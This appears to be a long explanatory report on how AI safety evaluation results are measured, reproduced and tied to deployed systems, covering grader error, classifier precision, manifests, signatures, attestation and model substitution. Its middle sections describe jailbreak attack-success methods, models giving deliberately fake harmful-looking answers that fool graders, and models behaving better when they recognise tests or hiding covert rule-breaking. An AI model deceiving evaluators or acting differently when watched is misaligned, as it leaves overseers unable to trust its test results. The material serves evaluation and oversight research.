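Readers who knew only the judge's overall accuracy would conclude that the second system was safer. Real judges do make uneven errors. The same paper cites Andriushchenko and colleagues, whose judges often mistook a safe reply typical of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one but rarely made that mistake with other models.

Running a judge model several times on the same item reduces only some errors. For Images 2.0, OpenAI ran its grader ten times on each image and used the consensus. This averages out random errors, but a mistake in how the grader interprets the policy will probably recur in all ten runs. Comparing the grader's verdicts with those of human experts can reveal such mistakes, provided the experts agree on what the policy forbids.

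### Looking for something rare

Many safeguards search a huge volume of harmless material for a few harmful items. Their precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, depends heavily on how rare harmful items are.

Suppose a classifier detects 90% of abusive images and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent ones, and one uploaded image in 100,000 is abusive. Ten million uploads contain 100 abusive images, of which the classifier finds 90. It also flags about 10,000 of the innocent images. Precision is 90 / 10,090, or 0.9%, so reviewers would look at more than a hundred innocent images for each abusive one.

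The same classifier would have far higher precision on a queue of images that users had already reported. If one in 100 of those is abusive, 10,000 images contain 100 abusive ones. The classifier finds 90 and wrongly flags about 10, for a precision of 90%. A developer that reports precision should therefore state how common the target was in the test, because customers need that figure to estimate the precision they will get on their own data.

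### What live data adds

OpenAI (2026) published a model card on November 16 for a classifier that detects child sexual abuse images, including AI-generated ones. The card has separate sections for offline evaluation, which uses a prepared test set, and online evaluation. OpenAI trained and evaluated the classifier with help from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American nonprofit that receives reports of such material.

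The live figures come from comparing the new classifier with OpenAI's existing tool on images that users had uploaded. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026), OpenAI estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while still finding about as many abusive ones, and that an image it flagged was about twice as likely to show abuse.

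These two findings are the same improvement measured in two ways. If the number of abusive images found stays the same while flags fall to 52% of their old level, precision rises by a factor of 1 / 0.52, or about 1.9. The improvement is valuable because it nearly halves the number of images people have to review, but it counts only once as evidence.

A ratio also doesn't show the actual level of precision. In the example above, a new classifier with the same improvement would produce about 5,250 flags, 90 of them correct, and precision would rise from 0.9% to 1.7%. An improvement from 40% to 77% would fit the same announcement. A reviewer needs to know the actual precision to plan a week's work.

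Live data includes the real mixture of uploads, which a prepared test set cannot supply, including the holiday photos and medical pictures that might trigger false alarms. But it is much worse at revealing what a classifier misses. The new classifier found about as many abusive images as the old tool did, but that comparison leaves out any images that both missed.

Reviewing a sample of unflagged images would hardly help. If reviewers checked 3,000 and found no abuse, the upper bound would be 0.1%, or 10,000 missed images in 10 million, while the example contains only 100 abusive images. Developers therefore need a test set of known abuse to measure detection, but such a set leaves out any kind of abuse that investigators have never found.

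Early results from other companies measured different things. Newsroom America reports three of them:

- Reviewers at fal, which hosts image-generating models, confirmed 72% of the classifier's high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse material.
- One in four flagged cases at invideo AI, a video-making service, led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, a content-moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations.

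The 72% is the precision for high-scoring images, so it leaves out any abusive images with lower scores. The ban figure depends on invideo AI's rules for banning people. The 90% is a detection rate for one kind of image. Averaging the three would be meaningless, and none can be transferred to a service with different users. AiSeek's *OpenAI image-detection tool cuts human reviews by 48%* (2026) cautions that the 48% comes from ChatGPT uploads and may not hold elsewhere.

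The most important figure in the card may come from a test set. In *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out that the classifier's main signal detected about 61.3% of abusive images tagged as showing Black children, against 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups reported. These images were therefore 2.5 to 4 times as likely to go undetected as those of the other groups. The live comparison could not have revealed this gap, because it counts only the images that the tools found.

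Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the essay, also led the paper that proposed model cards with results broken down by group. Rodriguez and colleagues say the gap matters for real children "if the test set is true to life". The groups are also rough, because the card relies on estimated race and uses American racial categories, which do not measure skin colour. Even so, the gap is too large to dismiss. Other makers of such classifiers do not publish model cards, so nobody outside those companies can tell whether OpenAI's classifier is worse than theirs or just better documented.

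### Attack-success rates that cannot be compared

An attack-success rate is usually the share of harmful goals that an attacker achieved, not the share of attacks that worked. Researchers differ on how many tries they allow for each goal.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* re-examines an experiment in which Huang and colleagues reported an 89% success rate for their attack on a Llama 2 model, against 31% for an older attack. The older attack refined a string of characters over 500 steps, added it to the prompt and collected one answer. The new attack collected 392 answers to each prompt, eight under each of 49 settings, and used a scoring model to pick the most promising one. A prompt with a 1% chance of working on each try would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time. These success rates therefore do not show which attack is better. A fairer test would have given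 the older attack 392 tries as well.

Simply repeating a prompt can succeed about as often as a sophisticated attack. Chu and colleagues tested 17 attacks, allowing about 50 tries per prompt, and the best succeeded on 88% of prompts against Llama 2 7B. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports an 83% success rate from sending the same prompts unaltered, 50 times each, with the model set to give very random answers. Different judges scored the two results, so the five-point gap means little, but most of the other attacks had scored below 60%.

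Some of those prompts were also harmless. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts in the political activities category, the researchers considered only one a clear violation of OpenAI's policy, seven borderline, and two plainly acceptable. A model that answers such questions will score badly on the test without having done anything wrong.

A model card can list the prompts, the rule for success, the number of tries and the judge's error rate for each system. Readers can then reject a bad comparison, but they usually can't correct it, because that often requires a record of every answer. The researchers ran new experiments because the existing records were not detailed enough. Two tests with identical procedures can also share a poor definition of safety. Many jailbreak studies treat refusal as safety, so a model that refuses to explain medication doses to a nurse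 gets a good score.

### Answers that deceive graders

The correction for grader error works only if the judge makes the same mistakes in the test as in the sample that people checked. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where this might not hold. Some models answered harmful requests with responses that looked harmful but were subtly wrong or useless in practice. These responses fooled every output-only judge the researchers tested.

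Suppose a model refuses 700 of 1,000 harmful requests, gives real help on 100 and gives fake instructions on the other 200. If a judge model counts the fake instructions as real help, the reported failure rate is 30%, three times the true rate. If the developer then trains the model to refuse those 200 requests openly, the reported rate drops to 10%. The model card would show a large safety improvement, although the amount of real help had not changed.

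That error exaggerates the danger, but fake answers can also hide it. An expert who sees wrong instructions may conclude that the model doesn't know the right ones, even though a differently worded request would draw them out. Panfilov and colleagues found that the tendency to give fake answers varied unpredictably even between models in the same family, so a developer cannot assume that a new model behaves like its predecessor.

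Ideally, a model card reports a check of whether the answers would work. Testers can run harmful code in a sealed environment, and specialists can examine a random sample of answers on biology. The card should give the size of the sample and the share of fakes. Panfilov and colleagues also detected the deception reliably with probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, but outsiders who can only send prompts cannot run them. Specialists cannot safely try out instructions for a weapon, so some doubt will remain about whether answers to the most dangerous requests would have worked.

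### Models that recognise tests

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, warns that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its failure rate will be lower in tests than in real use.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in them, but misbehaves in 5% of the situations it takes to be real. Its failure rate in tests is 5% of the remaining 20%, or 1%. In live use, if it never mistakes a user for a tester, the rate is 5%. Running more tests would make the 1% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the live rate.

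There is evidence that recognising a test can change what a model does, though it does not necessarily do so. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, reports on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules. The training cut the rate of these covert actions in OpenAI's o3 from 13% to 0.4%. It also made the models more likely to mention in their written reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became less frequent when the researchers altered that reasoning to show awareness of a test, and more frequent when they altered it to show unawareness. The researchers could not rule out that some of the improvement came from models recognising the tests.

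A developer can report how often the model's reasoning included remarks about being tested, and give separate failure rates for runs with and without such remarks. These figures fit naturally in the uncertainty field of a scope statement. The rate for runs without remarks is more informative, but it is still an imperfect measure of live behaviour, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Those runs may also differ in other ways, for example by being easier.

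Developers can make tests more realistic, for instance by replaying real conversations with the users' permission, and then compare the results with live monitoring. If a model breaks a rule in 0.1% of tests but monitors find violations in 0.5% of similar live sessions, the test result was too low. If the rates match, that is weaker evidence that the test was accurate, because the monitors may have missed violations in live use.

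## Making results repeatable: manifests, fingerprints and signatures

Machine-learning researchers have struggled for years to repeat one another's results. In 2019 the NeurIPS conference began asking authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist, which Joelle Pineau and colleagues described in a 2021 paper. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, compare it with two similar checklists. All three cover versions, settings, code and computing resources, but none covers which model an online service reported using for each answer. This omission mattered little when authors mostly tested models they had trained themselves, but safety testers now often send their questions to a company's servers.

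Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research*, use a scale with four levels of sharing: a written description alone, a description with code, a description with data, or all three. Sharing everything makes others more likely to get the same result, including any mistakes in it. Someone who writes new code and collects new prompts is less likely to match the original figure, but learns more about whether the conclusion holds.

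### What goes into a manifest

A reproducibility manifest is a machine-readable list of the exact files, versions, settings and fingerprints that others need to reproduce a result. A fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. The table shows a manifest for the hypothetical company whose assistant refused 980 of 1,000 requests for help with violent crime.

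| Field | Example entry | What it gives a checker |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | 3 March snapshot, named in all 1,000 responses | The model to call |
| Prompts | Standing instructions, version 7, fingerprint 51d0…c2 | The exact text around each request |
| Sampling settings | Temperature 0; at most 1,024 tokens; one answer per request | How the model chose its words and when it had to stop |
| Tools and filters | No web search; input filter version 3 on | What could have helped or blocked the model |
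| Judge model | Judge snapshot of 15 January; grading prompt, fingerprint 9e47…1b | The rule for counting a refusal |
| Code | Commit 8d03f1a, no unsaved changes | The program that ran the test |
| Data | 1,000 requests, fingerprint 7c1e…90 | Proof of having the same test set |
| Environment | Python 3.12.4; client library 2.8.1; run on 5 March | Software that might change the result |
| Raw outputs | 1,000 answers and verdicts, fingerprint e30b…4f | The means to recount the 980 |

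Outsiders can check only some of these entries. Anyone who has the file of requests can compute its fingerprint and compare it with the listed one. If they have the raw outputs, they can recount the refusals and check the judge model's decisions against the answers. They have to take the company's word for the temperature (which controls how randomly the model picks its words) and the absence of web search.

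The company itself may be wrong about such settings. *SaltBench* (Hickey, 2026) fixed the instructions for a set of coding agents down to the byte and described the agents as cut off from the network. A later version of the paper corrected the description, because the software running some of the agents had given them web search results in five runs. Testers should therefore fill in the tools entry from logs of what the model did rather than from the test plan.

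*Capability-Gated Conformance Testing of Quantum Error-Correction Decoder Libraries* (2026) has a manifest that other fields could copy. It records the path, role, size and fingerprint of every file that affects a verdict. It also records whether the code had changed since the last commit (a saved, numbered version), because otherwise the commit number might identify code that nobody ran. For models that people run on their own machines, *Caleta* (2026) would add the hardware, power state and degree of compression, and would publish failed runs as well as successful ones.

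Testers have to record all this during the run, because good packaging afterwards can't restore missing information. *Beyond Successful Play* (2026) includes a manifest with fingerprints of its released files and figures, but it acknowledges that nobody recorded some of the original model versions or weight fingerprints.

The raw outputs may be the most useful entry in the long run, because companies retire models. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) reports that ten of the fifteen models it names could no longer be queried on 17 August 2026. *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora* (2026) is better protected against this because it logs every model call, so others can recompute each figure without calling a model again. It also records the model behind each alias. For example, "gemini-flash-latest" meant Gemini 3.5 Flash in July 2026.

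### Hashes, signatures and public logs

The fingerprints in a manifest are usually cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns a file of any size into a string of fixed length, and SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters. The SHA-256 hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. Nobody has published two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so if your copy's hash matches the developer's, you can assume you have the same file.

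A hash does not identify who made the file. An attacker who replaces a model on a download page can also replace the hash printed beside it. Linking hashes together helps a little. In the run records that *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes, each entry includes the previous entry's hash, so changing one entry breaks the chain. But someone who can rewrite the whole file can also recompute all the hashes.

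*Self-Verifying Measurement Records* (2026) extends the idea to results. An auditor checks the hash of every stored measurement and recalculates each summary figure, such as a median, from the underlying data. A company could link its 980 refusals to the individual verdicts in the same way. This would expose an arithmetic mistake or a later edit, but not verdicts that someone invented from the start.

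A digital signature connects a file to a signer. The signer keeps a secret number, called a private key, and publishes a matching public key. Signing software uses the private key and the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone can use the public key to check that the signature fits the file and was made with the private key. In practice, private keys get stolen, and readers still need to know whose public key they are using.

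Public logs, which anyone can read and people can only add to, help people detect stolen keys and false identities. Meiklejohn, Blauzvern and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Learning Models Have a Supply Chain Problem*, trace the idea to the 2011 hack of DigiNotar, a company that issued certificates vouching for the identity of websites. Website owners can now search public logs for certificates they never requested. This makes a false certificate hard to hide, though it can't stop someone from issuing one. A model developer can likewise check a log for models that someone else has signed in its name.

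### Signing a model with Sigstore

Sigstore is an open-source project for signing software. It developed a tool for signing models with the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) and two companies, NVIDIA and HiddenLayer. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* announces version 1.0 of the tool, and CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, explains how to hash a model's many files. Together they describe this procedure:

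1. The tool hashes each of the model's files, including its weights and configuration. It can hash very large files in portions.
2. It lists the hashes in a manifest and puts the list into a standard form.
3. The developer, or the system that trained the model, logs in through an identity provider. Sigstore issues a certificate that ties a new public key to that identity and lasts just long enough to sign one model.
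4. The tool signs the manifest and adds the signature and certificate to a public log.
5. The developer uploads the model with the signature, the certificate and proof of the log entry.
6. A user downloads the model and names the signer they expect. The tool checks the signature and identity, hashes the downloaded files and compares them with the manifest.

Because the certificate is short-lived, developers have no permanent key to guard. Users can still check the signature after the certificate expires. The manifest in this procedure covers only the model's files, but a developer could sign a full reproducibility manifest too.

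If the signature check passes, the user knows that the named identity signed these files and that they haven't changed since, but not whether the model is safe or its published scores are right.

CoSAI distinguishes three kinds of signed claim: that a model has a particular hash, that someone built it by a particular process, and that it has some property, such as a test score. It accepts that signing does not guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. But it also tells users they can be sure of a model's score if the signed statement includes it, which goes too far. A signature on "our assistant refuses 98% of requests" shows only that the company made the claim. CoSAI expects users to lose trust in a signer who makes a false claim, but this works only if someone can find out that the claim is false.

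Many people run quantized models, which store rounded weights to save memory. To confirm that a quantized file came from particular original weights, someone has to repeat the rounding with the same software. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) examined 198 quantized-model repositories and found that the original weights were available for at most 148. None of the 198 recorded the software environment in the file's metadata, because the standard file format has no field for it, although 19 model cards named the software release in prose. A signature can show who published a quantized file, but these records don't let anyone confirm that the file is a faithful version of the model its card describes.

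Few developers have signed their models so far. Meiklejohn and colleagues report that fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the site's older signing option. They also cite a search that found 1,681 leaked access tokens for the site. Attackers could use these tokens to upload harmful models under other people's names. Signing protects well against such attacks if users check the signatures.

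### Committing to a plan before the results exist

A manifest can describe one run perfectly and leave out other runs that gave worse results. Developers can address this concern by writing a test plan before they run the tests and publishing a dated hash of it. When they later publish the plan, anyone can check that it matches the hash. The same method works for prompts that are too dangerous to release, because an approved auditor who sees them later can confirm that they are the ones the developer hashed.

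Panossian (2026) gives a careful example in *Does the way we write a theory change the program an LLM*, which tested whether the layout of a written theory affects the programs that language models build from it. Panossian sealed the plan on 4 August 2026 with several independent timestamps. Random numbers from a public US government source then decided which texts got which layout, so nobody could have fitted the plan to the assignment. The results failed 89 of 108 checks, and Panossian reported that the theory was not supported. Panossian also disclosed that three runs had to be repeated after a check on the local computer timed out.

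A timestamp proves that a plan existed by a certain date, but not that nobody had already run the test in private. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) avoids this problem by registering a plan for models that did not exist yet. The researchers fixed their methods on 25 March 2026 and then applied them to six models released later. A developer could similarly register its danger thresholds before it finishes training the checkpoint it will test. It could still seal several plans and reveal only the most flattering one, so the hash of each plan should go into a public log where readers can count them.

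Plans also need some protection against changes by the people carrying them out. In *Adversarial Test-Hardening for AI-Written Code* (2026), the software will not run the experiment if the plan differs by even one byte from the committed version, and every departure goes into an append-only file. Some departures are reasonable. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) registered hashes of all its files, then changed the plan after seeing three results so that an earlier pilot would count as the first run. The paper discloses this change, so readers can decide whether to count the pilot.

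### Why a rerun may not match

The university laboratory that repeated the 1,000 requests counted 976 refusals, four fewer than the company. Such a small difference can occur without either side making a mistake. Setting the temperature to 0 removes the deliberate randomness in a model's choice of words, but its answers can still vary.

Zhu and Zhang measured how often identical requests produce the same result. They asked a judge model on a company's servers to rank ten candidate answers, and repeated 100 such requests the next day without changing a byte. The full ranking matched in 78 cases, although everything the service reported about the model was the same on both days. In a later experiment, repeats within a day matched 80.5% of the time and repeats on different days 80.0%, so the delay did not explain the mismatches. Typical match rates at four providers were between 74% and 88%.

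The likely cause is that servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch size can affect the order of the arithmetic and hence the rounding. If two candidates are almost tied, a small rounding difference can swap their order. Zhu and Zhang could not confirm this on the companies' servers, so they also ran an open model on their own machine.

The researchers recorded the hash of the weights, the version of the serving software, the exact software image and the type of graphics card. They used software meant to give the same result for any batch size. They disclosed that they had not recorded the version of the graphics driver. On an otherwise idle machine, 98.7% of the properly formed rankings matched. With eight other streams of requests running, the figure fell to 89.3%. A nearly complete record did not make the results exactly repeatable, and a laboratory that gets different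 rates cannot rule out the driver as the reason.

Ranking ten answers of similar quality is an unusually sensitive test, as Zhu and Zhang acknowledge. In their 78% experiment, the top choice still matched in 95 of 100 cases, and 98.6% of the pairwise comparisons matched. A count of refusals should vary much less than a full ranking. Repetition also helps; in their simulation, two rankings that each combined five calls agreed 98% of the time. Developers should rerun at least part of a test and publish how much the results vary.

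Requiring a rerun to produce identical hashes would often be too strict. Lee (2026), in *Finite-Horizon Fisher Memory in Two-Sided Power-Bounded Recurrent Systems*, ran the same code with the same random seeds on a Mac and on a Linux machine. The numbers agreed to about 14 decimal places, but their hashes differed. Hashes suit inputs, such as prompts and code. For outputs, a manifest should state how close a rerun's results must be, for example within ten refusals of 980. Lee also warns that a successful hash check is "not an independent repetition of an experiment".

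### How much the public record contains

Most published test results are reported without even the basic settings. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks and put them into a common format. The results came from 30 organisations, through leaderboards, testing software and direct contributions.

Of 50,461 entries, each recording one model's result on one benchmark under one scoring rule, 96.5% lacked at least one setting needed for a rerun. The check required only the temperature and maximum answer length for ordinary tests, plus the testing software, the plan and the limits on the run for tests of agents. The temperature was missing from 93.9% of entries and the length limit from 95.6%. Even the remaining 3.5% may be hard to repeat, because the check did not cover random seeds or hardware.

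Both the developer and an outsider had reported results for 180 pairs of a model and a benchmark. The outsiders' entries contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. These figures depend on what the project's software collected, so a temperature setting mentioned only in a long PDF may count as missing. No benchmark record linked to a preregistered plan.

The study also found that 98.2% of 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party, often an outsider such as a leaderboard. Developers were the only source for 15.1% of results on tests of agents and only 0.8% on safety benchmarks. But when only one party reports a result, readers have no second figure to compare it with, even if that party is an outsider.

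Several organisations had reported the same measure in 181 groups of scores, and in 94 of those groups (51.9%) the scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold. That share can't be extended to all published scores, because the 181 groups are a tiny part of the collection and people may be more likely to retest scores that look odd. By a broader count, 7.2% of the model-benchmark pairs with more than one reporting party exceeded the threshold. The threshold also doesn't account for chance, which affects scores more on a benchmark with 100 questions than on one with 10,000. Since most entries lack their settings, readers usually can't tell whether a gap comes from chance, different prompts or an error.

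### Proving a score without showing the model

Outsiders cannot rerun a test on a model's weights if the developer won't share them. A zero-knowledge proof could let the developer prove a score without revealing the weights. The developer first publishes a commitment, which binds it to specific weights without revealing them. It then runs the test and generates a mathematical proof that those weights yield the reported score on the test questions. An auditor can check the proof without repeating the test.

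In the proof that *zkLLMPoT* (2026) sets out for a language model, the auditor sees the model's design, the test sequences, the commitment, the scoring formula and the claimed score. The weights and the model's internal calculations stay secret. A refusal rate would be harder to prove than a score from a simple formula, because a judge model's calculations would need a proof as well.

The main obstacle is the extra time and computing that such proofs require. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that researchers have produced them for small models, but that for the largest models they require orders of magnitude more time and computing than is commercially viable. None of the four vendors it examined offers them. Proofs that a developer trained a model in a stated way face a similar problem. Meiklejohn and colleagues found in 2025 that no such system had been shown to scale to large models.

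Secure hardware is the more practical choice for now. Some processors can run a program in a sealed area, called an enclave, that the machine's owner cannot read or alter. In a process called remote attestation, the processor hashes what it loads into the enclave and signs the hashes with a key that the manufacturer vouches for. For a safety test, the developer would load the weights, the questions and the scoring program. An outsider could then confirm, without seeing the weights, that a model with a certain hash got a certain score on that test.

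*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes earlier work that runs AI safety benchmarks this way, and proposes the same method for checking AI reviews of grant applications. According to the paper, zero-knowledge proofs require too much computation to be practical for models with tens of billions of parameters. An enclave avoids that computation because it runs the test and signs the result without building a mathematical proof of every step. But the outsider has to trust the chip's manufacturer and the security of its design, and security researchers have broken several such designs.

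Both methods prove that a calculation took place as described, so they will also certify the score from a faulty scoring program. The hash identifies the model that was tested, which may not be the one customers are using.

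## Linking the report to the system users reach

A safety report describes a system as it was when testers examined it, and the provider can change the system the next day without updating the report. In the earlier example, an assistant's refusals fell from 980 of 1,000 in March to 910 in June, after the company changed the snapshot and loosened a filter. The March report contained no errors, and every hash in its manifest still matched.

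*Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) defines a silent update as a change to a deployed system that materially affects users and that the provider does not publicly disclose. The June update would not have been silent if the company had published a note giving the new snapshot, the filter change and the date, but the March figure would still have been out of date. To know whether a report applies to the service they use, readers need a chain of custody, meaning an externally checkable link between the system testers examined and the one users reach.

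### What can change under one name

Providers can replace a model's weights without changing the name customers use to call it. They can also switch to a quantized (lower-precision) version of the same weights, which can alter answers. Together AI, which hosts other developers' models, discloses that it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, but Groq does not disclose the precision at which it hosts the same weights.

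The software that runs a model can also change its test results. Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026), in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, ran five open models on five serving programs and a reference library, using the same prompts, graphics card, 16-bit precision and temperature of 0. A small DeepSeek model scored 78.5% on school maths problems with the reference library and 61.9% with Ollama, a popular program. Its vulnerability to jailbreak prompts varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs. Those were extreme cases. In 17 of the 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the best and worst programs were less than six points apart. Pape and colleagues trace the differences partly to rounding and partly to default settings, which testers could correct if they knew about them.

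A new system prompt (the provider's standing instructions) can quickly change a system's behaviour. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes three incidents in 2025 in which altered instructions for xAI's chatbot Grok went live because of rogue employees or bad updates. It also describes faults in Anthropic's infrastructure that year, which worsened Claude's answers and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Those faults went undetected for weeks, and a duty to disclose changes would not have helped during that time because the company did not know about them.

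Filters differ between sellers of the same model. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not, so a refusal rate measured through one may not hold for the other.

Some products also contain a router, which sends each request to one of several models. OpenAI's GPT-5 product, launched in August 2025, combined a fast model, a reasoning model, a router and smaller fallback models. The essay *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* points out that *GPT-5 System Card* focused its evaluation on particular models within that system. Suppose a reasoning model refuses 99% of harmful requests and a fast model refuses 95%. If each receives half of the harmful requests, the product refuses 97% of them. If the provider then sends nine in ten requests to the fast model to save money, the rate falls to 95.4%, although neither model has changed.

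Tools can make an accurate model card misleading. A model that gains web browsing becomes vulnerable to prompt injection from web pages, which tests without browsing would not have covered. A company's chatbot may differ from its API in all these ways. Abraham and Bucknall examined seven providers that offer both, and none disclosed which dated snapshot its chatbot was running.

### What providers let outsiders check

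Abraham and Bucknall scored nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their scorecard has 29 questions on version names, changelogs, differences between the chatbot and the API, retirement of old models, safety evaluations, reproducibility and outside monitoring. They also scored seven hosts on four separate questions.

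One rater did all the scoring from public documents and ordinary API access, and recorded the evidence in more than 270 entries. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score. Where all nine companies scored zero, the researchers searched for counterexamples. The work was careful, but no one else scored the companies, so it is unknown how often another rater would have disagreed.

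| What the provider does | Providers |
|---|---|
| Offers versioned or dated model names | 9 of 9 |
| Publishes quantitative safety metrics | 7 of 9 |
| Documents a name that customers can pin to one snapshot | 5 of 9 |
| Lists the snapshot behind each alias | 2 of 9 |
| Names the tested snapshot in its safety evaluation | 1 of 9, partly |
| Lets outsiders match a response to the evaluation of the system that produced it | 0 of 9 |
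| Ties its content policy to a model version | 0 of 9 |
| Permits benchmarking in its terms | 3 of 9 |

The average score was 16.4 out of 37. OpenAI scored highest with 23 and Meta lowest with 8, though Meta's API was behind a waiting list for part of the study, which limited what the rater could check. Cohere earned a slightly higher percentage of its available points than OpenAI did, because its maximum excluded the chatbot questions, which did not apply to it. The scores measure what companies disclose, so a company with careful internal records could still score badly.

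Anthropic partly identifies the snapshot it tested. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that evaluations ran on the final released snapshot, which customers can call by a fixed name. But some figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest scores from several internal snapshots, including versions without safeguards. Reporting the highest score is a cautious way to estimate danger, but those figures may not describe the released model.

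Even when the snapshot is named, customers cannot confirm which weights, instructions and filters produced an answer, because the provider's server supplies the model name in the API response. Remote attestation could in principle confirm this, but Abraham and Bucknall found no provider that documents a way for outsiders to check.

The finding that six companies restrict benchmarking depends on how one reads five of the companies' terms. Cohere's terms mention benchmarking, while those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing products, which could plausibly cover it. Anthropic used such a clause in July 2025 to cut off OpenAI's access to Claude, and press reports listed benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. A university laboratory is an unlikely target, but its lawyers may still advise against publishing. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal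 safe harbour for good-faith testing in the public interest. To qualify, testers might have to disclose their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider.

### GPT-5, deepseek-chat and the hosts

OpenAI's card for GPT-5 reports safety scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". API customers call dated snapshots such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card does not specify which snapshot produced which scores. If an auditor tests a dated snapshot and finds a lower refusal rate than the card reports, the card may be wrong, or the auditor may have tested a different model. OpenAI could remove much of this doubt by adding one line with the dated name of each model it evaluated.

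DeepSeek's model name "deepseek-chat" has worked continuously since May 2024. Over 19 months, the model behind it went through ten documented releases. A company that approved the service after testing it in May 2024 could have run the same code throughout and seen no sign of a change. DeepSeek did list the upgrades in its public release notes, so customers who read them knew when to test again, and the upgrades were not silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition.

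Hosts may also keep offering a model after its developer has retired it. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Amazon's Bedrock service listed it until 10 September. Cohere retired one of its models in September 2025, and Bedrock kept serving it until August 2026. Customers who follow only the developer's announcements may be wrong about what their host is running.

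Replicate, another host, identifies each deployed version by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. A tester can record the hash and later call the same version again. Abraham and Bucknall argue that this shows providers could tie evaluations to fixed versions. The hash protects customers from routine upgrades under an unchanged name, but it protects them less from a dishonest host, because customers who see only the answers have to trust that the server is running the version they asked for.

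### Detecting a changed or substituted model

Outsiders can look for changes in a service by comparing its current answers with earlier ones. Chauvin and colleagues developed a cheap way to do this. They look for prompts where two possible first words are almost equally likely, so that even at temperature 0 the service sometimes gives one and sometimes the other. After a small change to the model, the service usually gives only one of them.

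To find such prompts, they send many very short inputs three times each and keep those that produce more than one answer. They collect 50 answers to each prompt they keep as a baseline. Each later check needs only three answers to each of five prompts.

The first test used nine open models that had been deliberately altered by known amounts. When comparing a randomly chosen changed model with an unchanged one, the method ranked the changed model as more suspicious 90% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hourly monitoring would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. At that cost, the next-best method that uses only a model's answers ranked the pair correctly 61% of the time.

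The team then monitored 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. Together AI's changelog confirmed one of these changes, in which the host had redirected the name of an old Mistral model to an entirely different model. Because the method responds to almost any change, including harmless ones, an alarm is a reason to rerun the safety tests but doesn't show that safety got worse.

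Other methods compare a reseller with the official service. Resellers have a motive to cheat because they can charge for an expensive model and supply a cheap one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 unofficial resellers whose services appeared in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints, each one model offered by one seller, from three popular resellers. Eleven failed a fingerprint test, which compares answers to special questions with those of known models. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 83.8% of medical exam questions correctly through Google and about 37% through the resellers.

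The resellers' harmfulness scores were sometimes lower than the official ones and sometimes higher, in some cases nearly twice as high. A safety paper based on such a service may therefore report results for a model that was never tested. Zhang and colleagues caution that a fingerprint match supports but does not prove a model's identity, and they do not extend their findings to the 14 resellers they did not test.

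*KBF* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a reseller is serving the official model by asking about obscure numerical facts. It keeps the questions that the official model answers the same way every time. Wrong answers are useful too, because a different model is unlikely to make the same mistake. It then asks the reseller the same questions and flags the reseller if the answers differ from the official model's more often than that model's own inconsistency would explain. In a field test, 7 of 28 endpoints on six platforms failed.

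For a model with public weights, testers can run their own copy. *API-TAIL* (Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses that copy to calculate how improbable each of the seller's answers is. Honest sellers choose different temperatures and other settings. These tend to make all the answers more or less improbable together, so the method first adjusts for this shift. It then counts the answers that remain very improbable. A high count suggests that another model wrote some of them.

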